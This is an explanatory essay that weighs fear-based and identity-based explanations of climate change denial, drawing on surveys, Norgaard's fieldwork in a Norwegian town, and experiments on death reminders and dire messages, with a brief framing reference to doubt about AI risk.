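# Fear, ideology and identity as causes of climate change denial, and what they suggest about doubt over AI risk

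## What climate denial is and what the rival explanations predict

Climate change denial is the dismissal of well-established findings that the planet is warming, that human activity is the main cause, and that the harm will be serious. Researchers also use the term when people accept these findings but live as though they did not. Researchers disagree about why denial happens. One explanation is that the danger frightens people, so they refuse to believe in it. Another is that believing in it would set them against their political or cultural group. Either explanation could also apply to people who doubt that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but psychologists and sociologists have had far longer to test these explanations on climate denial.

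*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the climate communication centers at Yale and George Mason University, cites six independent studies in which 90% to 100% of climate scientists were convinced that humans are causing global warming. In the centers' April 2026 survey of 1,068 American adults, 68% thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not. Asked about the cause, 27% attributed it mostly to natural changes. Only 54% knew that most scientists think global warming is happening.

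Some of this disbelief may be ignorance of what scientists think. But ignorance alone does not easily explain the gap between the parties. Branch (2026), in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity in March 2026, and that the gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Outright rejection is a minority view elsewhere too. *Gender differences in climate change denial in Sweden* cites polling in which an average of 22% of people across 21 countries believed that human-caused climate change is a hoax.

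### Three kinds of denial and four kinds of skepticism

The sociologist Stanley Cohen wrote about how governments and bystanders respond to news of torture and massacre. In *States of Denial* (2001), he distinguished three things a person might be denying, and later writers applied the distinction to climate change.

- **Literal denial** is the rejection of the facts. Someone who insists that global temperatures are not rising is in literal denial.
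- **Interpretive denial** accepts the facts and plays down what they mean. An example is the person who agrees that emissions are warming the planet but expects nothing worse than milder winters.
- **Implicatory denial**, a phrase Cohen himself called clumsy, accepts both the facts and their seriousness but not what follows for one's own life, morals or politics. A person who expects grave harm and does nothing, on the ground that someone else will deal with it, fits here.

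The sociologist Kari Norgaard described implicatory denial in a Norwegian town. It is the hardest of the three kinds to detect in a survey. In the Yale and George Mason data, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, yet 69% rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, so at least 35% were worried but seldom or never talked about it. Some of them may be avoiding a disturbing subject, while others may have nothing new to say about it. Cohen himself warned that people who stay silent can seem indifferent when they are not.

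Survey researchers mostly use different categories, three of which come from the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf: trend skepticism (the climate is not warming), attribution skepticism (it is warming, but humans are not the cause) and impact skepticism (humans are the cause, but the effects will not be very harmful). Poortinga, Spence and colleagues measured all three in *Uncertain Climate* (2011), using face-to-face interviews with 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010. Milder doubts were more common: 15% thought the climate was not changing (up from 4% in 2005), 18% attributed climate change mainly or entirely to natural processes, and 40% agreed that its seriousness was exaggerated. People who doubted one part of the science also tended to doubt the others.

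Capstick and Pidgeon (2013), in *What is climate change scepticism?*, added response skepticism, which is doubt that anything people do about climate change will work. They drew it from discussion groups with 47 members of the British public, then tested it in a survey of 500. Response skepticism correlated more strongly with a lack of concern than doubts about the science did. *The climate change skepticism questionnaire* (2023) includes all four categories in a 12-item scale.

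Trend and attribution skepticism are both forms of literal denial. In *Counteracting climate denial*, Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall (2024) also class impact skepticism as literal denial, but a person who accepts the warming and its cause and disputes only the severity fits interpretive denial better. They match response skepticism with implicatory denial, but these correspond less closely, because someone can think a carbon tax useless or unfair without denying anything. For that reason, Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues, in *Science Denial*, advise researchers to leave policy support and beliefs about effectiveness out of their measures of denial.

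The share of people who attribute climate change to humans depends a good deal on how the question is worded. A 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, described in the NCSE's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* (2026), offered "about equally" human and natural as an answer. Among those who thought the climate was changing, 36% chose that answer and 54% chose mostly or entirely human causes. That 54% is about 40% of everyone polled, compared with 48% in the Pew survey and 59% in the Yale and George Mason one. A difference of ten points between two polls that asked different questions means little.

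### Why "denial" is a loaded word

Calling a statement a denial means taking a side on whether it is true. Cohen described a further difficulty, which he called the denial paradox. Describing someone's "I didn't know" as denial assumes that she did know. He also pointed out that some denials are correct, as when a government falsely accused of a massacre says that none took place.

In *The Truth About Denial* (2020), the philosopher Bardon sets three conditions for denial: the person has little reason to believe the claim, has met good reasons to doubt it, and would not believe it without an emotional need to. These conditions separate denial from ignorance, from lying, and from wishful thinking where the evidence is thin. They are also very strict, and a poll that records 12% of Americans seeing no solid evidence of warming does not show what those people have read or what they need to believe.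 Poortinga and colleagues found that British skeptics had weaker opinions and more mixed feelings than people who accepted the science, which hardly suggests that the skeptics were resisting a truth they had already partly recognized.

The word also causes political offense. Scientific American's *Climate Deniers, You're Climate Deniers--Deal with It* reports that Myron Ebell, a longtime organizer of opposition to climate policy, complained that "it's meant to be offensive" and to recall Holocaust denial. Mendy and colleagues keep the term anyway, because "skepticism" is too flattering a term for people who do not weigh evidence as scientific skeptics do. Jylhä and colleagues keep "denial" but avoid "denialist". They treat denial as a matter of degree and note that laypeople may sincerely believe the science is unsettled.

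It is safest to use "denial" for the rejection itself and leave the motive open, since the rival explanations disagree about the motive. Even then, the word only fits when what is rejected is a settled fact, such as human-caused warming. The forecast that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, whatever its merits, is not settled in the same sense, so "AI risk skepticism" is a fairer name for doubt about it.

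### The dread account and the identity account

According to the dread account, people disbelieve in a catastrophe because believing in it would be too frightening. The sociologists Haltinner and Sarathchandra (2018) lay out the steps in *Climate change skepticism as a psychological coping strategy*. News about the climate arouses fear, and people can't relieve it by acting because the problem is complicated and one person can do little about it. People in that position tend to avoid information, which economists call the ostrich effect. For example, investors avoid learning about their risks when markets are unstable, and people who think they are likely to have a disease are more likely to skip screening. Avoidance explains why someone would stop reading about the climate, but not why they would announce that warming is a hoax. Haltinner and Sarathchandra therefore add a last step, in which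 the frightened person looks for a safer story and finds one in a conspiracy theory. They offer this as a hypothesis about some deniers, based on research on health, finance and conspiracy belief, without new data on climate deniers.

According to the identity account, people disbelieve because disbelief fits their political or cultural group, whether or not they are afraid of climate change. Jylhä and colleagues argue that once an issue has divided the parties, people take party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or media about what its supporters believe. By agreeing, they express and protect their place in the group. Climate policy also usually means regulation and taxes, which gives people who favor free markets a reason to doubt that the problem exists. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has a broader version, cultural cognition, in which people judge risks in line with the values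 of the groups they identify with.

Both accounts could be true of different people, or of one person at different times. *The political psychology of climate denial*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, lists both existential anxiety and social identity among the causes. The accounts also overlap, because falling out with one's own side is frightening too. But in the dread account people fear the catastrophe itself rather than a falling-out, and this difference leads to different predictions.

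| | Dread account | Identity account |
|---|---|---|
| Who denies? | Anxious people and those who feel powerless, whatever their party | Members of groups whose leaders or values oppose climate policy, anxious or not |
| What happens when the threat is made more vivid? | Denial rises, most of all where people see nothing they can do | Little change, or opposite changes in opposed groups |
| What happens when the facts stay the same but the messenger or remedy changes? | Little change, since the danger is as frightening as before | Denial falls when the messenger belongs to the group or the remedy suits its values |
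| Does knowledge narrow or widen the divide? | Neither in particular: more knowledge means more fear, and more avoidance, in every party | Widens it, since informed people are better at defending their group's position |

The top row is the weakest test. If denial succeeds as a defense against fear, a survey will find deniers no more anxious than anybody else. But people who never believed in the danger will be calm too. A finding that deniers report little worry therefore doesn't favor either explanation, and a supporter of the dread account can always answer that the deniers were anxious earlier.

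Changing the messenger is a much clearer test. If a Republican and a Democrat read out the same paragraph about sea levels, the threat is the same, so any difference in belief must come from the speaker. Changing the remedy is a less clear test, because a remedy that looks workable may also make people feel less helpless, and the dread account would then predict less denial too.

Evidence on whether knowledge increases climate belief is mixed. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that, in the Pew survey, education is associated with climate belief only on the left, which is roughly what the identity account predicts. Yet some of the studies that Mendy and colleagues reviewed found that teaching people about the climate raised belief among conservatives. The two results are compatible, because general education differs from lessons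 about the climate, and people who sign up for such lessons may be unusually willing to listen.

### Correlation, mediation and experiments

Most of the evidence on these predictions consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (a perfect straight line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (a perfect straight line, with both rising together). Suppose five people rate their conservatism as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their doubt about climate change, in the same order, as 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both averages are 3. To calculate r, we subtract the average from each rating, multiply each person's two differences, and add up the products, which gives 8. We then square the differences and add them up separately for conservatism and doubt, which gives 10 for each. Dividing 8 by the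 square root of the product of these two sums gives r = 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8.

Squaring r gives the share of variance, r², which is how much of the spread in one quantity the other accounts for. Here it is 0.64. Guessing the average doubt score, 3, for all five people gives squared errors that total 10. Guessing from conservatism, with the best straight line, reduces the total to 3.6, which is 64% less. Real correlations in this field are smaller. An r of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance, and an r of 0.1 for only 1%. This matters for the common finding that politics predicts denial better than anxiety does, because a correlation three times as large accounts for nine times as much variance. An r² of 0.64 doesn't mean that conservatism explains doubt in 64% of people, or that it causes doubt.

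Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. Suppose conservatives score 2 points higher than liberals on a ten-point scale of climate doubt, but only half a point higher than liberals who are equally convinced that society is fair as it stands. The belief in a fair society then mediates 1.5 of the 2 points. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, describes a real result of this form, in which system justification, the motive to see the existing order as fair and legitimate, accounted for part of the difference between conservatives and liberals on the environment. Such a result doesn't establish which came first, because the same numbers would appear if people began by doubting climate change and came to defend the existing order as a result.

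An experiment can settle which way cause and effect run. Suppose a survey finds that anxious people doubt climate change less than calm people do. Anxiety might reduce doubt, believing in climate change might make people anxious, or something else, such as the news they watch, might affect both. Now suppose 200 people are assigned by coin toss to read either a frightening article about the climate or one about gardening, and then everyone rates their doubt. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike in politics, temperament and everything else, apart from chance differences. If the group that read the frightening article ends up clearly more doubtful, the article caused the difference. Bardon's third condition, that the belief would vanish without the emotional need, is also a claim about what would happen if one thing changed, so a one-time survey cannot test it. Jylhä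 and colleagues complain that research on ideology and denial relies too heavily on correlations.

Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to grow up Republican, so they vary the speaker or the proposed policy and infer the role of identity from how people react. The effects they find may also fade. In one study that Mendy and colleagues reviewed, skeptics grew less skeptical after a structured discussion of climate scenarios, but a year later their skepticism had returned to its original level.

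## How a Norwegian town kept climate change out of daily life

Much of the case for the dread account rests on fieldwork in one Norwegian town, where nearly everyone accepted that the climate was changing and hardly anyone did anything about it. Kari Norgaard did the fieldwork from June 2000 to May 2001, then published two articles about it in 2006 and a book in 2011. The town had about 14,000 inhabitants, and she gave it the pseudonym Bygdaby.

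Norgaard (2006), in *We Don't Really Want to Know*, explains why Norway suited her question. Americans who ignore climate change may not know about it, may think scientists disagree, may be too poor or too busy to act, or may have no interest in politics. Norwegians were wealthy, well educated and politically active, and no country had a higher newspaper readership. If people there did nothing, something other than ignorance or hardship was probably stopping them. Norgaard also had personal reasons for choosing Norway. Hulme recounts in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026) that she is a third-generation Norwegian-American who had lived there as a teenager and spoke the language.

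She interviewed 21 women and 25 men, among them farmers, students, retired shopkeepers, Communists and members of the Christian People's Party. In interviews of one to two hours, she asked about life in the town, and then about the biggest challenges facing the town, the nation and the world. When people didn't mention global warming, which was often, she asked about the strange weather, then whether they believed the climate was changing, whether they talked about it with friends and what responsibility Norwegians might have. She also attended local meetings, read the newspapers and watched regional television news, noting the topics nobody raised.

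### A winter without snow

The weather that year was hard to overlook. November was 5°C warmer than the 30-year average, and the first snow did not come until late January, about two months later than usual. The ski resort opened on December 26 with a single run of artificial snow, and about three dozen employees started their season late. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned. Norgaard acknowledges that one warm winter may not be evidence of climate change, but many residents connected the two. Journalists did too, and she counted 34 stories on climate change in Norway's three largest newspapers between November and January.

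Residents knew a good deal about climate change. A county employee in his fifties compared recent winters with those of his childhood, and linked the difference to rising greenhouse gases and drought in Africa. One local politician was sure that the climate was changing but not that pollution was the cause. Norgaard met one man who said he was unconcerned and a couple of people who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant.

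Norgaard (2011), in *Living in Denial*, reports that residents did not write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or cut down on fossil fuels. At the strategy meetings she attended, local political, volunteer and even environmental groups did not discuss global warming. People remarked on the odd weather, shook their heads and changed the subject.

National surveys showed worry falling over the same period. In *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank, Norgaard (2009) cites figures showing that the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% in 2001. Ottar Hellevik, a Norwegian sociologist who analyzed the surveys, thought that people could not live with so much pessimism for long and had begun to look for brighter signs. He also considered whether they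 had come to trust that the problem was being handled. That seems unlikely, since in 2001 only 14% expected the environment to improve and 31% expected it to get worse. Worry may also have faded because the subject was no longer new, and the surveys don't rule that out.

### From fear and guilt to silence

Norgaard's explanation begins with how people felt when they did think about climate change. Some were afraid. A father in his thirties thought the earth might be uninhabitable in a hundred years, and a student said she often got frightened when she sat down and thought about it. Norgaard interprets this as a threat to what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called ontological security, a person's confidence that their own identity and the world around them will carry on much as before.

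People also felt helpless. Governments had just failed to reach agreement at climate talks in The Hague, and even a sudden end to emissions would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. They felt guilty too. The county employee knew that his family's flights added to the problem, but he wanted his children to have the same vacations as their friends, and he expected that doing more would strain his relationships with his wife and children. Climate change also threatened national pride, because Norwegians thought of themselves as environmental leaders and many people in the town knew that the country was failing to meet its targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions.

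Only some of these feelings count as dread under the dread account. Fear for the planet's future does, and so does the helplessness that makes the fear hard to relieve. Guilt about flying does not, because a person can feel it without expecting a catastrophe. The discomfort of belonging to a country that breaks its promises is closer to the identity account, although the group is a nation and nobody is protecting it by rejecting the science.

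Norms, the unwritten rules about what to say, feel and pay attention to, also kept climate change out of daily life. Residents valued toughness and self-control, so anyone who sounded frightened or confused did not fit in. Few people could speak easily about climate change, which made it an awkward subject. Residents mostly paid attention to the past and the local area. Monuments, traditional dress and dialect reminded them of their history, and Norgaard found that it was more normal for them to think about the town 200 years ago than 20 years ahead. Thinking about climate change requires imagining the future and places such as the South Pacific, which they did not ordinarily do.

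People could both follow these norms and control their emotions by limiting how much they heard about the climate, not thinking too far ahead and concentrating on something they could do. A Society of Environmental Journalists review of Norgaard's book mentions diligent recycling as an example of something they could do. One man held his hands in front of his eyes as he told Norgaard that "people want to protect themselves a bit."

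When climate change did come up, residents told stock stories that made it less uncomfortable. They said that Norway was a small country, had been poor until recently and was full of simple people who lived close to nature, and that America was the real culprit. National newspapers repeated that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gases with 4% of its population. Comparing total emissions made Norway look almost innocent, but Norgaard points out that the two countries' emissions per person were not so far apart.

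Some of the stories came from the government and the oil industry. One was that Norway should build two gas-fired power plants and sell the electricity abroad, because gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal. Another was that pumping more Norwegian oil would help the climate, because a cut in production would raise the price of oil and make coal more competitive, and because other countries' oil caused more emissions per barrel to produce. Norgaard counts these stories as denial because both projects raised Norway's own emissions, which the country had promised to limit. But calling them denial assumes that they are wrong or that people believed them for comfort. Someone could believe that Norwegian gas replaces foreign coal because of how energy markets work, without being in denial.

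Oil also gave the country a reason to avoid the subject. Norway had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years, and much of its high standard of living came from the proceeds. Its carbon dioxide emissions in 2001 were 20% above the 1990 level, although its Kyoto limit allowed greenhouse gas emissions to rise by only 1%. Norgaard argues that by not talking seriously about global warming, residents helped to keep this arrangement going. Their silence plausibly had that effect, but this doesn't establish that they kept quiet because of the oil. None of the residents she quotes gives oil income as a reason for avoiding the subject.

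### What makes the denial social

Norgaard uses the term "socially organized denial" for a community's shared habits of keeping a known, disturbing fact out of talk and attention. This takes more than one person, whereas a man who finds a lump can hide from his fear on his own by putting off seeing the doctor. Suppose a guest at a dinner in Bygdaby brings up melting ice caps, and the others go quiet and then ask about her children. Nobody has disputed what she said or told her to stop, but she has learned that the subject is unwelcome and may not raise it next time.

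*Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from Norgaard's book, takes its underlying idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel. He argued that people learn from those around them what to ignore, and that what they ignore comes to seem naturally irrelevant only afterward. Norgaard describes the result as a "double reality", in which people know about climate change but carry on with an everyday life where it hardly exists. A teacher told her, "We live in one way, and we think in another."

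If silence is a habit that people learn from each other, they can learn it without ever being afraid, which complicates the dread account. A child might grow up in Bygdaby hearing adults talk about the weather but never about emissions, and assume that this is normal. Fear might then explain how the habit began but not why most people keep it. Some of the people Norgaard interviewed were frightened, but she could not tell how many of the others were quiet out of fear.

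### How much one town can show

Norgaard concedes that it is impossible to prove that denial caused the inaction. People seldom notice themselves avoiding a thought, and a researcher who hears nothing about the climate at a meeting can't observe why nobody mentioned it. The extent of the silence is also a little uncertain. Her 2006 article says that the local newspaper did not discuss global warming, but her summary of her 2011 book says that local and national newspapers linked the warm winter to it.

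Still, several residents told Norgaard that they avoided thinking about climate change, and some said why. Those statements are the best evidence in the study, but residents made them in answer to a sociologist's questions, and people may find it easier to say they do nothing out of fear than out of laziness or lack of interest. In her other 2006 article, *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, Norgaard claims only that people avoided the subject "in part" because of the emotions it raised.

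A simpler explanation is that residents saw little point in discussing climate change because none of them could stop it alone, just as people ignore the eventual death of the sun. Norgaard would reply that these people were not resigned about everything. Many were active in politics, and the frightened student did antiracism work, although no individual can end racism either. This weakens the futility explanation but doesn't rule it out, because antiracism work can at least produce results in one's own town.

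Norgaard's own observations raise a more serious difficulty for the dread account. She noticed people using the same strategies to avoid thinking about global poverty and human rights abuses. Poverty abroad does not threaten a comfortable Norwegian's future, so guilt and helplessness must be enough to produce this kind of avoidance without fear of catastrophe. She also expects less psychological denial among Indigenous communities in the Arctic, which are among the most exposed to climate change. If fear of the danger were the main cause of denial, these communities should be among the most tempted to avoid the subject.

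Norgaard chose people partly because they were articulate, knew about local affairs and got on well with her, so her interviews can't show what share of the town was afraid. She did look for variety, choosing interviewees from six of the nine active local political parties and sometimes asking them to suggest people who disagreed with them. But she didn't compare the town with another, such as one where people felt less guilty or earned less from oil, so it is hard to say which parts of her explanation matter.

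Many researchers had assumed that people would act if they understood the problem, and 46 mostly well-informed people in a country that did little are a good counterexample. One town can't show that the emotional explanation holds elsewhere, but Norgaard cites some evidence that it does. In interviews by the sociologist Ann Nilsen, a 23-year-old Norwegian said that a guilty conscience made her try not to think about the environment and the Third World. In American focus groups from 1999, people said they cared deeply about global warming but kept steering the conversation toward more familiar topics, such as moral decline. The researcher who ran the groups blamed frustration at a problem with no visible solution. These studies make it unlikely that Bygdaby was unique, and they point to helplessness and guilt at least as much as to terror.

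### From silence to disbelief

Norgaard's subjects practised implicatory denial, although she labels their stock stories interpretive denial. Very few residents doubted the science, and none that she quotes called it a hoax. In the University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), she says her research is about people who believe in climate change but ignore it or fail to act. Harding (2015), in *Living in Denial*, a review of Norgaard's book, similarly says the residents had many motives to deceive themselves but, unlike right-wing politicians who dispute the science, no interest in deceiving others.

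In her World Bank paper, Norgaard attributes literal denial to campaigns by fossil fuel interests rather than to fear, and notes that the Americans who believe the hoax claim are disproportionately Republicans. She says such campaigns were almost exclusively an American problem. That helped make Norway a good place to study avoidance among people who accept the science, but it also means Bygdaby offers little evidence about how people respond when campaigns encourage them to disbelieve it.

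Haltinner and Sarathchandra try to connect avoidance with disbelief. They hypothesize that frightened people first avoid information and then adopt a comforting conspiracy theory. They could draw on decades of research on avoidance. Early work by the psychologist Suzanne Miller distinguished "monitors", who seek out information about threats, from "blunters", who distract themselves. It suggested that about a third of people avoid information about a problem they cannot control. Later studies found that people were more likely to avoid information when they were very anxious and had little faith that they could do anything. Climate change seems likely to cause both feelings.

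The evidence for the conspiracy half is less direct. Fear, anxiety and powerlessness are correlated with belief in conspiracies, and some studies suggest that stressful situations can make even people who are not anxious by temperament more likely to believe in them. In another study, people who lacked a sense of control thought their enemies had more influence. Haltinner and Sarathchandra infer that believing in a conspiracy can be comforting because it blames a confusing situation on a single culprit. Believing that warming is a hoax would also remove the reason to fear it. They also point out that climate skeptics are more likely than other people to believe in unrelated conspiracies.

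But none of these studies showed that fear had turned anyone into a climate skeptic. Haltinner and Sarathchandra cite climate research on paralyzing emotions, including Norgaard's, that is mostly about people who accept the science. To apply it to skeptics, they assume that avoiding the subject and rejecting the science have the same cause, which may not be true.

A 2014 American survey that they cite offers little support for the idea. Asked why they doubted climate change, about a third of skeptics said they had not noticed any change in the weather, 18% said that temperatures vary naturally, and 12% mentioned conflicting scientific evidence. Only 5% said that news reports about climate change were fake, the listed answer closest to a conspiracy theory. But people may not know their own motives, and a frightened person might well settle on natural variation as a respectable reason for doubt.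 If so, the comforting story need not involve a conspiracy, and the research on conspiracy belief is less relevant.

The hypothesis also struggles to explain why denial varies with politics. Haltinner and Sarathchandra themselves report that American skeptics are disproportionately conservative, white, male and evangelical. Fear would explain this pattern only if these groups were more frightened of climate change than others or felt more powerless against it. A defender could say that frightened liberals stay silent, as people in Bygdaby did, while frightened conservatives hear from their own politicians and news channels that warming is a hoax and are relieved to believe it. That explanation is coherent, but it implies that who denies the science depends on party, and that fear only makes denial more attractive.

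Haltinner, Ladino and Sarathchandra later collected data from skeptics themselves. *Feeling skeptical* (2021) found that those who called climate change a hoax reported less worry and dread than other skeptics. Both accounts allow for calm deniers, so experiments that frighten people are a better test of them.

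## Whether frightening people makes them disbelieve

The dread account predicts that more frightening messages will produce more denial, at least among people who see no way out. Two psychological theories explain how that could happen. Terror management theory concerns the fear of death, and the extended parallel process model concerns warnings that leave people with nothing useful to do.

### Reminders of death

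Terror management theory dates from the 1980s. It holds that people are uncomfortable knowing they will die, and that they ease this discomfort with cultural values that give life a purpose beyond survival (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). Experimenters usually trigger this process by asking people to write about their own death.

In the theory, people respond to thoughts of their own death in two stages. First they push the thought away, perhaps by turning to something else or by telling themselves that they are healthy. A few minutes later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death but the thought still comes to mind easily, they cling more tightly to their worldview. This means the beliefs about nation, religion or politics that make them feel part of something that will outlast them.

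Wolfe and Tubi (2019) suggest in *Terror Management Theory and mortality awareness* that news of deadly heat waves and floods might set off both stages. If a conservative who distrusts regulation and an environmental activist watch the same report about a flood, then according to the theory, the conservative may become more dismissive of climate change and the activist more determined to fight it. Wolfe and Tubi call their argument a thought experiment and expect these defenses to help climate action in some cases and hinder it in others. The theory combines the dread account with the identity account, because it holds that fear motivates people to respond and their group determines how.

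Gerber and Anaki (2024), in *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, tested both stages on 219 American Democrats and Republicans recruited online. Some participants answered 15 true-or-false questions about death, such as whether they were very much afraid to die. The rest answered similar questions about pain. After the questions, some participants went straight to a 16-item measure of climate denial, scored from 1 to 6, while others first spent five minutes on a word puzzle. The puzzle gave conscious thoughts of death time to fade so that the second stage could begin.

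People who filled in the denial scale immediately after answering questions about death scored lower than those who did so after answering questions about pain (3.37 against 3.69). The p-value was 0.033, which means that if death reminders made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. The dread account predicts the opposite result. The finding also fits poorly with terror management theory, because people pushing away thoughts of danger might be expected to push away the danger of climate change too. Gerber and Anaki suggest that people pay attention to a threat once it seems immediate. They may be right, but if the theory can explain a fall in denial as easily as a rise, neither result tests it very well.

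After the puzzle, denial seemed to be higher among Republicans who had thought about death, as Gerber and Anaki had predicted. To show that the reminder of death affected Republicans differently after a delay, they needed to find a three-way interaction, in which the reminder's effect depends on both the delay and the party. They did not find one (p = 0.359). When they analyzed the Republicans separately, the result was significant only after they adjusted for how politically active each person was. With that adjustment, Republicans who had answered questions about death scored 4.01 after the delay, and those who had answered questions about pain scored 3.41.

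The adjustment is risky because participants reported their political activity after answering the questions about death. Gerber and Anaki cite evidence that thinking about death makes conservatives more politically active. If it did so here, the adjustment could distort the comparison by treating an effect of the death reminder as a pre-existing difference.

The unadjusted averages for Republicans raise a further doubt.

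| Republicans' average denial score | Measured at once | Measured after the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about death | 3.57 (37 people) | 3.99 (22 people) |
| Questions about pain | 3.95 (28 people) | 3.38 (27 people) |

With the delay, denial was 0.42 points higher in the death group and 0.57 points lower in the pain group. So more than half of the apparent effect comes from people who had not been thinking about death. Terror management theory doesn't explain why a word puzzle would make people who had been thinking about pain more accepting of climate science. The groups were so small that chance is the most likely explanation, and it could just as well account for the rise in the death group. Gerber and Anaki treat the delayed effect only as a reason to run a larger study. Republicans in the study scored 0.81 points higher than Democrats overall, a gap more than twice as large as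 the immediate effect of the death questions.

### Whether the death effect is real

Until about ten years ago, the evidence for Gerber and Anaki's predictions would have looked strong. Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments on reminders of death, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. An effect of 0.8 would place about 79% of the people who had thought about death above the average of those who had not.

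Larger experiments have not found anything like this. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment, this time with 2,220 participants in 21 labs. In the original, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The effect did not appear in the repeat, either in labs that had advice from the original researchers or in those that did not. The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero.

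The result of a single analysis can depend on arbitrary choices, such as which participants to exclude. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) therefore analyzed the same data in many ways. Most of the analyses, which they summarized on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gave evidence against the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, in which thinking about death did not make 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online more patriotic.

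Selective publication may explain much of the earlier success. The psychology blog Replication Index points out that hardly any of the published estimates are below zero. Small studies produce noisy results, so if the true effect were weak, a fair number of them should have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. That so few did suggests researchers left many disappointing results unpublished.

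One part of the theory has held up better. Rife and colleagues asked 3,447 people in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then filled in missing letters in words, some of which could be completed in a way related to death ("COFF_ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee"). Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, so writing about death does put it on people's minds. But the effect was stronger when people did the word task immediately than when they first read an article about a renovated hotel. Most terror management researchers expect the reverse, because they think people suppress thoughts of death at first. Gerber and Anaki's word puzzle depends on this expectation.

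Rife and colleagues did not test whether thinking about death makes people defend their worldview. That reaction is how fear would lead to climate denial, and the other replications did not find it. Klein and colleagues allow that the effect may depend on conditions that nobody yet understands, or that no longer exist. If so, the theory might still be true of some people, but it can't currently explain why any particular person denies climate change.

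### Alarm without a remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why health warnings sometimes fail. Suppose a leaflet tells a family that their house may contain radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. They first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If they aren't worried, they throw the leaflet away. If they are worried, they judge whether a ventilation system would work and whether they could afford one. If they think both are true, they will try to control the danger by having the house tested. Otherwise they will try to control their fear instead, by not thinking about radon or by deciding that the leaflet is a scare story.

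On this model, alarming messages about climate change seem likely to backfire, since nobody can stop it alone. The model predicts that people will be tempted to reject a message that describes the catastrophe in detail without offering a remedy, but will be persuaded if the same message includes a workable one. Haltinner and Sarathchandra's account of frightened people who turn to conspiracy theories is similar, but unlike the model, it doesn't predict which messages people will reject. A full test needs four groups to compare a mild and an alarming message, each with and without a remedy.

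The best-known experiments on the subject nearly match this design. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Children will suffer from a problem they did not cause, and someone who needs to believe that people get what they deserve can protect that belief by deciding that global warming isn't real. On this view, people are frightened partly by the loss of a fair world, an idea close to system justification.

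The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first of two experiments, in which researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, using statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." The students then read an article that began with the same facts about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic version became more skeptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world, while those who read about solutions became less skeptical.

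The two endings differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered hope. The result could mean that fear caused disbelief, that hope reduced it, or that fear causes disbelief only when hope is missing. The extended parallel process model predicts the last of these, but the experiment had no group that read about both the catastrophe and the solutions.

For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 volunteers online. According to Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half sentences about justice failing. Everyone then watched two alarming videos by an environmental charity. In one, a train representing climate change sped toward a small girl. Volunteers who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were then 29% more skeptical than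 the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

If the result is reliable, this experiment is good evidence that the sentences affected people's answers, but it doesn't test the effect of fear. Both groups watched the same frightening videos. People who had just been thinking about justice might also have given more skeptical answers after a calmer video, but no group watched one.

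The result may not be reliable. With 45 people in two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Messages about climate change almost never have effects that large. When a small experiment does produce a significant result, it has usually overestimated the effect, because only an overestimate would have been big enough to reach significance. In 2021, Willer and Feinberg, with Abeles and other colleagues, called the original studies underpowered in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* and proposed to repeat them with a total of 6,860 people.

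In a 2018 experiment, Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made people see it as riskier and feel more inclined to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. The main effects did not reappear, according to the entry *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* in FORRT's replication database. It is therefore uncertain whether the message persuaded anyone, but neither experiment gives any reason to think that it drove people into denial.

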